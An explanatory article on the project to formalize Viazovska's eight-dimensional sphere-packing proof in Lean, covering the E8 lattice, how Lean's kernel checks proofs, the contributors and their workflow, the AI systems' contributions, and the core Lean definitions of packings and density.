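# The human-led project to formalize the 8-dimensional sphere-packing proof in Lean

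## The theorem, and what it means to formalize a proof

The sphere-packing problem asks how much of space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016 the Ukrainian mathematician Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions, where the best arrangement puts the balls' centres on the E8 lattice, a highly symmetric grid of points. She received a Fields Medal for this in 2022. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange at her university, EPFL in Lausanne, began to formalize the proof. This means writing its definitions and every step of its reasoning in Lean, a language strict enough for a program to check them. They and a few colleagues worked in private until they opened the project to the public in June 2025. Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., then completed the formal proof in five days. It had finished by late January 2026, and the announcement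 followed on 23 February.

### The packing problem and the E8 lattice

Space is infinite, so "how much of it the balls fill" needs a definition. Draw a large ball of radius R around the origin, compute the fraction of its volume that the packing P covers, and let R grow:

density of P = lim sup, as R → ∞, of Vol(P ∩ B(0, R)) / Vol(B(0, R))

(The definition uses the limit superior because the fraction might keep oscillating instead of settling. This is the highest level to which the fraction keeps returning.) Solving the problem in a given dimension means finding the largest density that any packing can have there.

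In one dimension the balls are intervals, which leave no gaps when laid end to end. In two dimensions they are discs, like coins on a table. Coins in square rows cover about 78.5% of the table (Murtagh, *OpenAI cracks the hidden math*, Scientific American), and shifting every other row so that each coin touches six others raises that to 90.7%. In three dimensions the best packing is the way grocers stack oranges. Johannes Kepler asserted this in 1611, and Thomas Hales first proved it in 1998.

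| Dimension | Densest packing | Density | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intervals end to end | 100% | immediate |
| 2 | hexagonal | π/√12 ≈ 90.7% | Thue; many credit Fejes Tóth with the first rigorous proof |
| 3 | stacked hexagonal layers | π/√18 ≈ 74.0% | Hales, 1998 |
| 8 | E8 lattice | π⁴/384 ≈ 25.4% | Viazovska, 2016 |
| 24 | Leech lattice | π¹²/12! ≈ 0.19% | Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska, 2016 |

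The jump from 3 to 8 reflects how little carries over from one dimension to the next. Stacking the best layers from the dimension below usually gives a poor packing, and Cohn (2022), in *The work of Maryna Viazovska*, writes that for most dimensions nobody knows what the best packing looks like, or even whether it is orderly. In July 2026, *Optimal Extensions of Cross-Sections* (2026) gave the same five dimensions as the only solved ones, with only best known packings elsewhere. In September, Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture*, presented a proof for dimension four, where the density is π²/16, about 61.7%. Lean has checked only parts of that proof.

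Cohn gives a short construction of E8. It starts with the eight-dimensional checkerboard lattice, which consists of all points whose eight coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum. (The three-dimensional version is one of the orange piles.) Nearest neighbours, such as the origin and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), are √2 apart. The deepest holes in the lattice are at points like (½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½). This point is √(8 × ¼) = √2 from the origin, the same as the distance between neighbours, so one more ball of the same size fits exactly in each hole. In d dimensions the corresponding distance is √(d/4), so the extra ball does not fit below eight dimensions and fits loosely above eight. Neighbouring holes are only 1 apart, too close for both to hold a ball, so the construction fills only the half whose coordinates have an even sum. These holes form a shifted copy of the checkerboard, so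 they are at least √2 apart. Together with the original points they make up E8, the set of points whose coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, and have an even sum.

Its density takes only a few lines. The centres are at least √2 apart, so the balls can have radius √2/2 before they collide. The plain grid of whole-number points has one point per unit of volume, the checkerboard keeps half of those, and its shifted copy in the holes doubles the count again, so E8 has one ball per unit of volume. The density is therefore just the volume of one ball. In eight dimensions a ball of radius r has volume π⁴r⁸/4!, and (√2/2)⁸ = 1/16, which gives

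π⁴ / (24 × 16) = π⁴/384 ≈ 0.2537.

The E8 packing fills about 25.4% of eight-dimensional space. This is less than the 74% for stacked oranges in three dimensions because balls fill high-dimensional space poorly. Balls of radius ½ centred on the whole-number grid in eight dimensions cover only about 1.6% of the space, a sixteenth of what E8 covers.

The hard part is to show that no other arrangement, regular or irregular, is denser. Viazovska's proof avoids cutting space into cells and comparing their shapes, which seems hopeless in eight dimensions because there are far too many shapes to consider. It builds instead on the linear programming bound, a theorem Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies proved in 2003 that turns any function with certain properties into an upper limit on the density of every packing. Numerical work then brought that limit to within a billionth of a billionth of a percent of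 E8's density, which was convincing evidence that E8 is optimal but not a proof. A proof needed a function whose limit is exactly E8's density, π⁴/384. Viazovska built one, called the magic function, from modular forms, which are functions on the upper half of the complex plane with very strong symmetries. Showing that it satisfies the conditions of the 2003 theorem solved the problem in eight dimensions. Her paper is 23 pages long, and within a week she and four co-authors had extended the method to dimension 24.

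### How Lean checks a proof

A proof in a journal leaves a good deal to its reader: a standard fact without a reference, a change of variables done in the head, an "it is easy to see". In Lean the author has to supply everything that the software cannot work out by itself. Here is a complete theorem, the fact that two even whole numbers have an even sum (anyone who wants to show that adding two points of E8 gives another point of E8 will need it):

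```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two integers m and n, names the assumptions that they are even `hm` and `hn`, and ends with the claim that m + n is even. The rest is the proof. In Lean, `Even m` means that some integer r satisfies m = r + r, so the two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions into integers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n and leaves the remaining arithmetic to `omega`, a routine that handles simple equations between whole numbers.

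Lean's users call commands of this kind tactics. Tactics assemble a far longer and more explicit proof, which then goes to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Because of this check, nobody has to trust the tactics. A bug in `omega` might make a good proof fail, but it should not get a false theorem past the kernel. For the same reason, the check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the lines.

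The kernel does not check whether the definitions match the intended ones. If someone had defined `Even` to mean "divisible by three", a nearly identical proof would pass, and the theorem would be a true statement about multiples of three, despite the name `Even`. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) call the finished proof correct in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, with a footnote explaining that "correct" means the Lean kernel has verified it. A person still has to read the Lean definitions of "packing", "density" and "E8" to confirm that they match the usual ones.

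`Even` comes from mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. People curate it and review each addition, and a new project can build on anything already there. Where mathlib has a gap, the project has to fill it first. The sphere-packing team repeatedly ran into such gaps. For example, Viazovska's function consists of integrals along paths in the complex plane, and mathlib had only limited tools for these.

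A large formalization also needs some way to work on the later steps before the earlier ones are ready. Lean provides a placeholder, `sorry`:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this version with a warning, and other proofs can use `even_sum` immediately. A team can therefore state its main theorem early, derive it from a handful of intermediate results whose proofs are still sorrys, and divide up the work of proving them. However, a statement whose proof is a sorry may be false, and then any proof that relies on it does not establish its conclusion. A development counts as finished only when it is "sorry-free", meaning that no sorry remains in any result the main theorem depends on.

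To keep track of that chain, the team has a blueprint, a human-readable version of the proof that is much more detailed than the published paper. The blueprint, *Sphere Packing in Lean* by Birkbeck, Hariharan and colleagues, records that Viazovska wrote the original text at the suggestion of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a well-known advocate of Lean. Others have since revised it. Software links each definition and theorem in the text to its counterpart in the code and draws a dependency graph, with a node for each statement and arrows showing which statements rely on which. The colours of the nodes show how far the Lean work on each statement has got, so a newcomer can look for a result that nobody has proved in Lean yet but whose prerequisites are ready.

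Strictly speaking, the team set out to formalize the blueprint, whose argument departs from the 2016 paper in places. Most notably, near the end it uses a different proof, by Seewoo Lee, of two inequalities that Viazovska's function must satisfy.

The code is in a repository on GitHub. Anyone who wants to change it submits a pull request, a numbered proposal that shows exactly which lines would change. The maintainers review it, ask for revisions if needed, and either merge it into the main version or decline it. The maintainers are Christopher Birkbeck, Hariharan, Lee and Bhavik Mehta, the four leaders listed on the project's website, *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean*. Lean can confirm that a contribution contains no logical error, but the maintainers must judge whether the code is readable, avoids repeating what mathlib already has, and states its results generally enough for other people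 to use. Much of the work after Gauss's completion concerns these qualities.

### Why formalize a proof that nobody doubted

Until recently, formalizing a proof from current research could take specialists months or years, as Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* notes. The best-known example of why the effort can be worthwhile also comes from sphere packing. Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture combined about 250 pages of argument with enormous computer calculations, on which every part of the argument depended. Twelve referees spent more than a year on it but did not manage a thorough, independent check of the code. In January 2003 Hales announced the Flyspeck project to verify the proof formally, using proof checkers older than Lean. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the original proof in 2005, and the paper reporting Flyspeck's success came out in 2017.

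Hariharan (2025), in *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8*, a master's thesis written as part of the project, tells this story largely to contrast it with Viazovska's proof. There was real doubt for Flyspeck to remove, though Hales said even then that this was only part of the motive and that formal methods were fundamental to the long-term growth of mathematics. Viazovska's proof left no comparable doubt, because it is short and its central argument does not depend on large computations that referees cannot follow. "You just start reading the paper and you know this is correct," the Princeton mathematician Peter Sarnak said in Quanta Magazine's *Sphere Packing Solved in Higher Dimensions* the month the proof appeared. Ten years later, Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that the correctness of the result "was never in doubt", in a passage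 that Hariharan and his co-authors quote. A formal proof could therefore add only a little to anyone's confidence in the E8 theorem, so the project must have had other reasons.

The earliest of them was personal. In a blog post on the project's history, the project's maintainers trace it to a meeting between Hariharan and Viazovska in November 2023, and to the idea that he might learn the mathematics of eight-dimensional packing from her by formalizing her proof. Formalizing a proof in Lean can help a student learn it because he can't skip over a step he hasn't understood, as he could when reading a paper.

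Hariharan's thesis also gives a more public aim, which was to find out what Lean could handle. People had formalized recent research before, including the proof of Marton's conjecture by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao, which was formalized in Lean in three weeks, before they had submitted their paper. But Hariharan thought that formalizing a result as prestigious and subtle as Viazovska's, within a few years of its Fields Medal, would be a landmark. The proof is also a difficult test because it draws on the geometry of lattices, Fourier analysis, complex integration and modular forms, and a gap in mathlib's coverage of any one of these holds up the rest.

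The project also aims to produce code that others can use. Hariharan and colleagues describe the goal as a "readable, maintainable, and reusable proof artifact", with supporting material for later work in related areas. In practice this means proving facts about modular forms in the generality that later number theorists will want, even when the packing theorem needs only a special case, and contributing the generally useful parts to mathlib. This adds work, most of which someone who wanted only a sorry-free proof of the theorem could skip. Hariharan and colleagues say that Gauss took a more direct route, which did not fully meet the project's objectives. The kernel's acceptance of the proof shows that Lean is capable of formalizing it, but not whether anyone understands the proof better or how much of the code another project could reuse.

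## Who took part and how the work was organised, 2023 to January 2026

On 29 November 2023 Kevin Buzzard gave a lecture at EPFL about teaching mathematics to a computer. Hariharan went mainly to say hello to Buzzard, who had introduced him to Lean at Imperial College London, Hariharan's home university, and had supervised his first formalizations there in the summer of 2022. *Projects*, a page on Hariharan's website, describes two of them. One, on splitting fractions of polynomials into simpler fractions, became part of mathlib. Viazovska, who holds EPFL's chair of number theory, came to hear what Buzzard had to say. Buzzard introduced the two at the reception afterwards. Hariharan later described them as "simply two curious people who wanted to learn something" in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*.

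They first met to discuss the project in late February 2024, according to a history that the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project published two years later. The project's README, by Birkbeck and colleagues, gives March 2024, the date that most accounts repeat. In the three months after the first meeting, they created a repository, wrote some basic Lean code and produced the first version of Viazovska's blueprint. Utensil Song, a contributor from the Lean community, helped them set up the blueprint.

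### The private year

Hariharan and Viazovska decided to keep the repository private until it held enough groundwork for outside contributors to build on. However, on 31 May 2024, Viazovska announced at an Edinburgh workshop for women and mathematicians of minority gender that she and others were formalizing her theorem.

Three people joined soon afterwards. Christopher Birkbeck, a number theorist at the University of East Anglia, had already been adding modular forms to mathlib, much of it with the number theorist David Loeffler. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had found his own proof of the two inequalities at the end of Viazovska's argument, and the team adopted it because it looked easier to formalize. Gareth Ma, a third-year undergraduate at the University of Warwick, was looking for a formalization project that suited his interests in number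 theory and analysis.

The maintainers credit Ma with nearly all of the sphere-packing infrastructure, the code that defines a packing and proves the basic facts about it. A clumsy definition at this level causes problems in every later file. Over the summer of 2024, Ma, Birkbeck, Lee and Hariharan formalized several of these basic facts, built a framework for the linear programming bound and began on the theory of modular forms. Hariharan spent that summer in Lausanne as a research intern under Viazovska.

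In late August, shortly before returning to London, Hariharan ran into Bhavik Mehta at EPFL. Mehta, an experienced Lean user at Imperial, became the supervisor of Hariharan's master's project, which was to construct the magic function in Lean. The two worked on it from then until June 2025. Over the same period, Birkbeck and Loeffler proved the main results needed for the dimension formula, which gives the number of independent modular forms of each weight, and Lee assembled what he would need for his proof of the inequalities. Ma had moved to Oxford for a master's degree and was less active.

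The repository stayed private through all this, now because the team did not want to affect Hariharan's master's work. Presumably his examiners had to be able to tell which parts were his. Keeping it private meant that for more than a year nobody outside this small group could contribute code, although people knew about the project from the Edinburgh announcement. Hariharan's thesis won Imperial's prize for the best final-year individual project.

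### Opening the project to the public

On 13 June 2025, Viazovska announced that the repository was now public in her talk *Formalizing the sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (Viazovska, 2025), at the Big Proof workshop at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) dates the talk to July, but the institute's listing and the team's own posts give 13 June.

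Shortly before the talk, the team set up a website, a dashboard of tasks and a public channel on Zulip, the main chat platform for Lean users. Pietro Monticone helped with all three and with the automatic checks that run on every proposed change. On the day of the talk, Hariharan (2025), in *Announcements*, welcomed readers to the channel and credited Viazovska with initiating the project and helping to write the blueprint.

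Two days later Patrick Massot, a mathematician and long-standing Lean contributor, asked in *Complex analysis* (Massot, 2025) for a precise description of what the project needed from that field. Buzzard asked whether the team still had to integrate along a path made of two sides of a square and a quarter of a circle, which mathlib could not handle. Birkbeck replied that they did, but that a colleague had explained how.

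The wider community offered advice before it contributed code. Its first pull request, number 105, came from Aaron Hill, Alex Nguyen and Julian Berman. In September Kim Morrison created a label in mathlib for pull requests connected with the project, so that people could find them easily. Around the same time Hariharan started his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and brought in two people there, David Renshaw and Yongxi (Aaron) Lin, a fellow doctoral student. Hariharan (2025) still treated success as uncertain in the abstract of a Cambridge seminar on 9 October, writing that it would be an important milestone for formalization "if this project succeeds".

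### Whether it was EPFL's project

News coverage and casual summaries sometimes treat the formalization as EPFL's. Six people are named as authors of the blueprint, and they worked in these places:

| Person | Where they worked | Main part in the project | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryna Viazovska | EPFL, Lausanne | first text of the blueprint; public announcements | no |
| Sidharth Hariharan | EPFL to August 2024; then Imperial College London; Carnegie Mellon from autumn 2025 | magic function; coordination | yes |
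| Christopher Birkbeck | University of East Anglia, Norwich | modular forms | yes |
| Seewoo Lee | University of California, Berkeley | quasimodular forms and the inequalities | yes |
| Gareth Ma | University of Warwick, then Oxford | basic definitions and facts about packings | no |
| Bhavik Mehta | Imperial College London | magic function; supervision of Hariharan's thesis | yes |

The founders met at EPFL and began the work there. Viazovska also supervised Hariharan at EPFL, first as an exchange student and then as an intern. After August 2024, Viazovska was the only one of the six in Lausanne, and none of the four maintainers worked there. When the project opened to the public, its leaders were in Norwich, Berkeley and London.

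EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) describes the formalization only as an "international project" that followed a meeting in Lausanne. Carnegie Mellon's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026) presents Hariharan, by then a student there, as the leader of the effort. The maintainers describe the project on *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean* as "an online, open-source collaboration", which fits better than attributing it to either university.

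Hariharan and colleagues thank the trading firm G-Research for sponsoring the weekly meetings and Carnegie Mellon's Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics for travel money. They also thank the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, a new American institute that Avigad directs, for advice on AI policy.

Auguste Poiroux, who helped to start Math, Inc., the company that finished the proof, was also a doctoral student at EPFL in Lausanne. He and Viazovska both acknowledge a philanthropic fund that supports research on autoformalization there. That research was separate from the sphere-packing project. Poiroux was not one of the project's maintainers, and the maintainers did not know what Gauss was doing in the last weeks before it finished.

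### From the blueprint to merged code

The team turned many of the blueprint's statements into separate tasks and posted them online, where, according to Scientific American, members of the Lean community could reserve one. This gave volunteers who arrived in the summer of 2025 work that was small enough to finish and that nobody else was already doing.

Monticone (2024) had written instructions for a similar system the year before, for a different Lean project on equational theories. Each task in that project was a GitHub issue, a numbered entry in the project's to-do list, and began in the dashboard's column for unclaimed work. To take a task, a volunteer wrote "claim" under the issue. If nobody else had it, the software assigned it to them and moved it to the next column. Volunteers could hold only one task at a time and could give it back by writing "disclaim". After submitting a pull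 request, they linked it to the issue, and the task moved on again. The sphere-packing project may have used different commands, but its dashboard had the same purpose, to stop two people from working on the same lemma.

People also made arrangements in conversation. In late October 2025 Evan O'Dorney offered to take one step in a proof about sums over lattices, and wrote on Zulip to check that it was still free. Hariharan thought so but referred him to Lin, who was in charge of that part. Lin had not subscribed to the channel and saw the message five days later. ("Yes you can go for it!")

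After taking on a task, the volunteer copied the repository, wrote the Lean code on a separate branch and submitted a pull request. Under the README by Birkbeck and colleagues, a pull request can be merged only if it passes the automatic checks, a reviewer approves it, and it doesn't conflict with changes others have since made to the main version. The volunteer also updated the blueprint so that the dependency graph showed the statement as done.

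A computer can check the first condition in a few minutes, but the second takes time from someone who knows that part of the project. Each maintainer mostly reviewed what he knew best. Birkbeck reviewed modular forms, Hariharan the magic function and Lee the inequalities. The maintainers describe their editorial standards as "fairly strict", though less so than mathlib's. A proof that Lean accepted could therefore still wait for weeks or come back with requests for changes.

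Many people could contribute to a single task, as they did with pull request 229, which aimed to prove the "double zeroes" formula. This formula rewrites part of the magic function as a squared sine times a single integral. Hariharan had worked out the argument on paper in his thesis. In December 2025 he, Mehta and Viazovska led a working group on sphere packing at ItaLean, a workshop in Bologna, and Monticone opened a Zulip thread for the group (Monticone 2025, in *Projects*). In that thread, Hariharan set the group's first objective, which was to prove the formula from the lemmas just before it in the thesis, temporarily leaving a `sorry` in place of the proof of one result that those lemmas relied on.

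Tito Sacchi, an undergraduate at the University of Pavia, led the work. Late on the first evening he posted that he had repaired some of the day's definitions and started on the first integral. Two days later he was stuck on a change of variables that takes half a line on paper. He needed it because the project's code described each path of integration by a function that traces it out, while the theorem he wanted to use was about ordinary integrals between two numbers. Michael Rothgang, another participant, had suggested proving a special case as a separate lemma, and within the hour Sacchi posted a statement of one, with a sorry in place of the proof. In January Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT, reported good progress on a list of other results that Sacchi needed. Sacchi was planning to write his bachelor's thesis under Viazovska in Lausanne.

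### The packathons

By autumn 2025 the project had contributors on two continents who knew each other mostly through written messages. Hariharan started a weekly meeting for them. Hariharan (2025) described it in *Weekly Packathons @ CMU* as a brainstorming session for the project's open tasks and thanked Renshaw for the name "packathon". The first was on Monday 20 October at 5:30 p.m., in the Hoskinson Center and on Zoom. That was 10:30 p.m. in Britain, and from the following week they met at 11 a.m.

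During the first session, which ran into the evening, the participants got one pull request merged and made progress on two others. They worked mostly on the Poisson summation formula, which relates the sum of a function over a lattice to a sum of its Fourier transform and is needed to prove the linear programming bound. When Moritz Doll asked on Zulip why they could not use the version in mathlib, Mehta explained that it covered only sums over the integers, in one dimension. Doll then pointed to a "rather slick" proof that would work for any lattice. Hariharan said that the team was following a more elementary textbook proof because its intermediate results would be useful generalisations of what mathlib had, which he called "an opportunity for a bit of library building".

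This choice delayed the team. Three months later the formula was still unfinished, and the list of topics for 20 January 2026 included two options for it, reviving the old pull request or starting from scratch.

Other sessions dealt with the double-zeroes formula and a technical problem about functions that depend only on distance from the origin. Besides Renshaw, Lin, Sacchi and Freer, the regulars included Matthew Cushman and Stefano Rocca. People could join with little experience of Lean. After his first session, in late October, Cushman said he would read the topology chapter of an introductory Lean textbook that week and then perhaps look at a lemma that Lin had suggested. By January he had a pull request on a theorem of Whitney's about smooth even functions, which the team wanted for the problem about functions of distance.

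The meetings paused in December. Hariharan found them "largely productive" but wanted more structure, so when they resumed on 13 January, now on Tuesdays, he put the topics to a vote beforehand. Each session was to open with up to ten minutes on the week's progress, followed by 30 to 45 minutes on the topics chosen by vote. The last 15 to 30 minutes were set aside for live review of pull requests, which had been piling up.

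### AI help before the completion

Pull requests had piled up partly because AI systems had also been writing them since the autumn. The team welcomed these contributions. In late October 2025, Vikram Shanker of Harmonic offered the team the use of Aristotle, the company's system for writing Lean proofs. Many of those involved became early users. Several pull requests containing Aristotle's proofs followed within weeks, and Monticone submitted most of them.

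Soon afterwards Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. also contacted the team. In September, the company's system Gauss had produced a 25,000-line formalization of a strong form of the prime number theorem. At a meeting with Lichtman and his colleagues, the team learned that Gauss had filled 30 of the project's sorrys, including a version of a contour integral that had held the team up for months. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) dates the start of the collaboration to November 2025. It lists facts about modular forms, functions that depend only on distance, and basic sphere packing among the results that this earlier version of Gauss proved.

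It is hard to tell how much of the remaining work the 30 sorrys covered, because a sorry can stand for one line of arithmetic or a whole chapter. Pull requests from Gauss began to arrive, but Math, Inc. submitted only some of what it had proved, and then the maintainers stopped hearing from it. They write that it took more than two months to find out why, so the silence must have begun by late November. They assumed that the company had lost interest. Poiroux said in Scientific American that it was too small to improve its system and work on the project at the same time, "so we focused on the AI".

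AI-generated pull requests went through review like everyone else's. Avigad says the team accepted them, revised them until they met its standards and then incorporated them. But there were soon more than the maintainers could keep up with. On 5 December Hariharan (2025), in *PRs*, thanked the people running Aristotle and Gauss on the repository and asked them to check the queue first, because there had already been two cases of duplicate or redundant work. He added that he had a number of pull requests to review and hoped to get to some of them in Bologna. Eleven days later Lee, also a maintainer, asked on the same thread whether anyone could review one of his pull requests.

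**The Bologna challenge.** In mid-November Monticone and Lorenzo Luccioli, the organisers of ItaLean, had approached the team with another idea, a public test of autoformalization, which they then designed together. They would pick three tasks, one from each main part of the project: modular forms, the magic function and the inequalities. Each AI system would get the statements and proofs in ordinary mathematical language, with only the project's repository and mathlib as context, and a fixed time limit. The team insisted that this was a challenge and not a competition, meant to show how far the technology had come.

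To keep the challenge fair, the organisers wanted to run the systems themselves, so they asked every company for direct access to its model. Only one company, which the maintainers do not name, was both interested and able to take part. The others said they could not give access, and the team postponed the challenge until it could find more participants.

Even so, the condition was sensible. If a company runs its own system and submits the result, outsiders can check the proof in Lean, but they cannot see how many attempts it took, what it cost, or whether an employee helped. The challenge would have given the team independent information on all of this for three pieces of its project, but the team had none when Gauss completed the rest.

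At ItaLean, on 11 December, Hariharan and Viazovska gave a joint talk in which they reviewed the AI contributions so far, discussed how to improve them and invited AI companies to join. Freer got in touch shortly after the workshop. He had written Lean 4 Skills, a set of instructions that helps Anthropic's model Claude write Lean. He submitted 36 pull requests in a few weeks, and the maintainers had merged 16 of them by the time they wrote their history.

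The maintainers say only that 16 had been merged "so far", so the other 20 were not necessarily bad, and after the end of January the maintainers had a much larger body of code to examine. The AI model had made proofs much easier to write, but someone still had to read them, and 36 pull requests from one person in a few weeks was a lot for four maintainers with other jobs, two of them doctoral students.

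In January 2026 two of the maintainers tried what they called "vibe proving", in which a person describes what they want and lets a language model write most of the Lean. To prove a version of the residue theorem, Birkbeck used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with Freer's instructions. The theorem is a standard result that gives the integral of a function around a closed path from the function's behaviour at the points inside the path where it blows up. It belongs to the part of complex analysis that Massot and Buzzard had asked about in June.

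Hariharan used three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.2, to work on a result about packings that the project needed and had long listed as an open task. A periodic packing repeats along a lattice, as E8 does. In any dimension, the highest density that periodic packings can approach is also the highest that packings of any kind can approach, so an upper bound for periodic packings is enough. By January the maintainers were using AI on gaps in the proof. They chose the gap, worked on it in view of their colleagues and remained responsible for the resulting code.

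*Progress on the Sphere Packing Project* (Hariharan, Lee and Birkbeck, 2026), a talk given on 21 January at the online meeting Lean Together, covered what the team had achieved and the problems that remained. Six days later the packathon met only on Zoom because snow was blocking Hariharan's street. The topics up for the vote were the Poisson summation formula, the result about periodic packings, and whether certain integrals in the magic function were finite. The project was 23 months old and had been open to contributions from anyone for the last seven and a half months. On 30 January Math, Inc. told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the proof.

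## Stating the theorem in Lean and proving the upper bound on density

The theorem that Gauss proved is a single line of Lean that the team had written before Gauss started. It states that the highest density that packings in eight dimensions can reach equals the density of the E8 packing. Whether the line means this depends on the definitions behind it, and the kernel cannot check that they are the right ones. Hariharan and colleagues state that people wrote all of these definitions. After the announcement, in a Zulip thread that Hariharan (2026) opened, *Discussion for Autoformalization*, Buzzard asked whether Gauss had needed any key definitions of its own. Birkbeck replied that he thought people had made all of them.

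### Packings, balls and density

The first definition introduces packings (the comments, which start with two dashes, are additions):

```lean
structure SpherePacking (d : ℕ) where
  -- a set of points in d-dimensional space
  centers : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))
  -- a distance
  separation : ℝ
  -- a proof that this distance is positive
  separation_pos : 0 < separation := by positivity
  -- a proof that different centres are at least this far apart
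  centers_dist : Pairwise (separation ≤ dist · · : centers → centers → Prop)
```

A structure in Lean is a record with named fields, and anyone who builds one has to fill in every field. In the packing structure, two fields hold data and two hold proofs, so nobody can construct a packing whose centres are too close together. With `by positivity`, Lean tries to prove automatically that the separation is positive, so in easy cases the user doesn't have to supply that proof.

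The balls are missing from the record. The blueprint's opening chapter, *Sphere packings* in *Sphere Packing in Lean*, describes this as a conscious choice. The centres and the separation already determine the balls, and they are much easier to work with than a region made of infinitely many balls. To enlarge a packing, for example, one multiplies the centres and the separation by the same number. Lean computes the region when a theorem needs it:

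```lean
abbrev SpherePacking.balls (S : SpherePacking d) : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d)) :=
  -- all points closer to some centre than half the separation
  ⋃ x : S.centers, Metric.ball x (S.separation / 2)
```

The separation only has to be a lower bound on the distances between centres, so the same centres can appear with a smaller separation and smaller balls. This doesn't affect the theorem, because those packings have lower densities and the theorem is about the highest density.

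Two more definitions give the density:

```lean
-- the fraction of the ball of radius R that the packing covers
def SpherePacking.finiteDensity (S : SpherePacking d) (R : ℝ) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  -- covered volume divided by total volume
  volume (S.balls ∩ ball 0 R) / (volume (ball 0 R))

-- the limit superior of these fractions as R grows
def SpherePacking.density (S : SpherePacking d) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  limsup S.finiteDensity atTop
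```

The limit superior gives a density even to packings whose covered fraction does not converge, so the theorem covers them too. For example, someone could pack balls tightly at distances between 1 and 10 from the origin, leave the space from 10 to 100 empty, pack tightly again from 100 to 1,000, and so on. Kim Morrison's separate Lean statement of the three-dimensional problem, *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, also uses the limit superior over growing balls.

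The symbol ℝ≥0∞ stands for the non-negative real numbers together with infinity. Mathlib measures volumes in this number system, and every collection of numbers in it has a least upper bound. That matters for the next definition:

```lean
def SpherePackingConstant (d : ℕ) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  -- the least upper bound of the densities of all packings
  ⨆ S : SpherePacking d, S.density
```

A set of real numbers with no upper bound has no least upper bound, and Lean sets its supremum to 0 by convention. If the team had used real numbers, they would have had to prove that densities are bounded before they could rely on the definition. With ℝ≥0∞, the definition makes sense immediately, and the easy proof that no density exceeds 1 can come later.

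One of the first facts to prove is that scaling a packing does not change its density. If every centre moves c times as far from the origin and the separation also grows by a factor of c, then the volume covered inside the ball of radius cR is cᵈ times the volume originally covered inside the ball of radius R. The volume of the ball grows by the same factor, so the covered fraction is the same. It is therefore enough to consider packings with separation 1.

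### Periodic packings and E8

A periodic packing looks the same after certain translations. The team's definition extends the one for packings, so it has the same four fields and every theorem about packings applies to it:

```lean
structure PeriodicSpherePacking (d : ℕ) extends SpherePacking d where
  -- a set of translations, closed under addition and subtraction
  lattice : Submodule ℤ (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))
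  -- translating a centre gives another centre
  lattice_action : ∀ ⦃x y⦄, x ∈ lattice → y ∈ centers → x + y ∈ centers
  -- there are gaps between the translations
  lattice_discrete : DiscreteTopology lattice := by infer_instance
  -- the translations span the whole space
  lattice_isZLattice : IsZLattice ℝ lattice := by infer_instance
```

Without the last field, someone could choose a "lattice" consisting only of the translation by zero, and every packing would count as periodic.

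For periodic packings there is a much more convenient formula for the density. The lattice Λ divides space into identical cells, each of volume V. If each cell contains N centres and the separation is r, then

density = N · Vol(B(0, r/2)) / V.

The formula needs a proof because density is defined using growing balls rather than cells. The blueprint's chapter *Density of packings* proves it by counting. A ball of radius R contains about Vol(B(0, R))/V lattice points, and the only uncertainty comes from cells that cross its surface. If no point of the cell around the origin is farther than L from it, the true count lies between Vol(B(0, R − L))/V and Vol(B(0, R + L))/V. Multiplying by N gives the number of centres, with a similar error near the surface. Increasing a ball's radius by a fixed amount C multiplies its volume by ((R + C)/R)ᵈ, which approaches 1 as R grows, so the upper and lower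 estimates of the fraction covered by a periodic packing approach the same limit. According to Hariharan's thesis, the team formalized much of this basic theory in July and August 2024.

The team defined the E8 lattice in two ways and proved in Lean that they agree, as the blueprint's chapter *The E_8 lattice* describes. One definition is the condition on coordinates (all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, with an even sum), which makes it easy to check whether a given point belongs. The other lists eight basis vectors and takes all combinations of them with whole-number coefficients. This form is more useful for showing that the lattice spans the space and for computing the volume of its cell, which is 1. The packing itself takes a few lines:

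```lean
noncomputable def E8Packing : PeriodicSpherePacking 8 where
  -- the balls have radius √2 / 2
  separation := √2
  lattice := E8Lattice
  centers := E8Lattice
  -- the proof about distances follows here
  centers_dist := by ...
```

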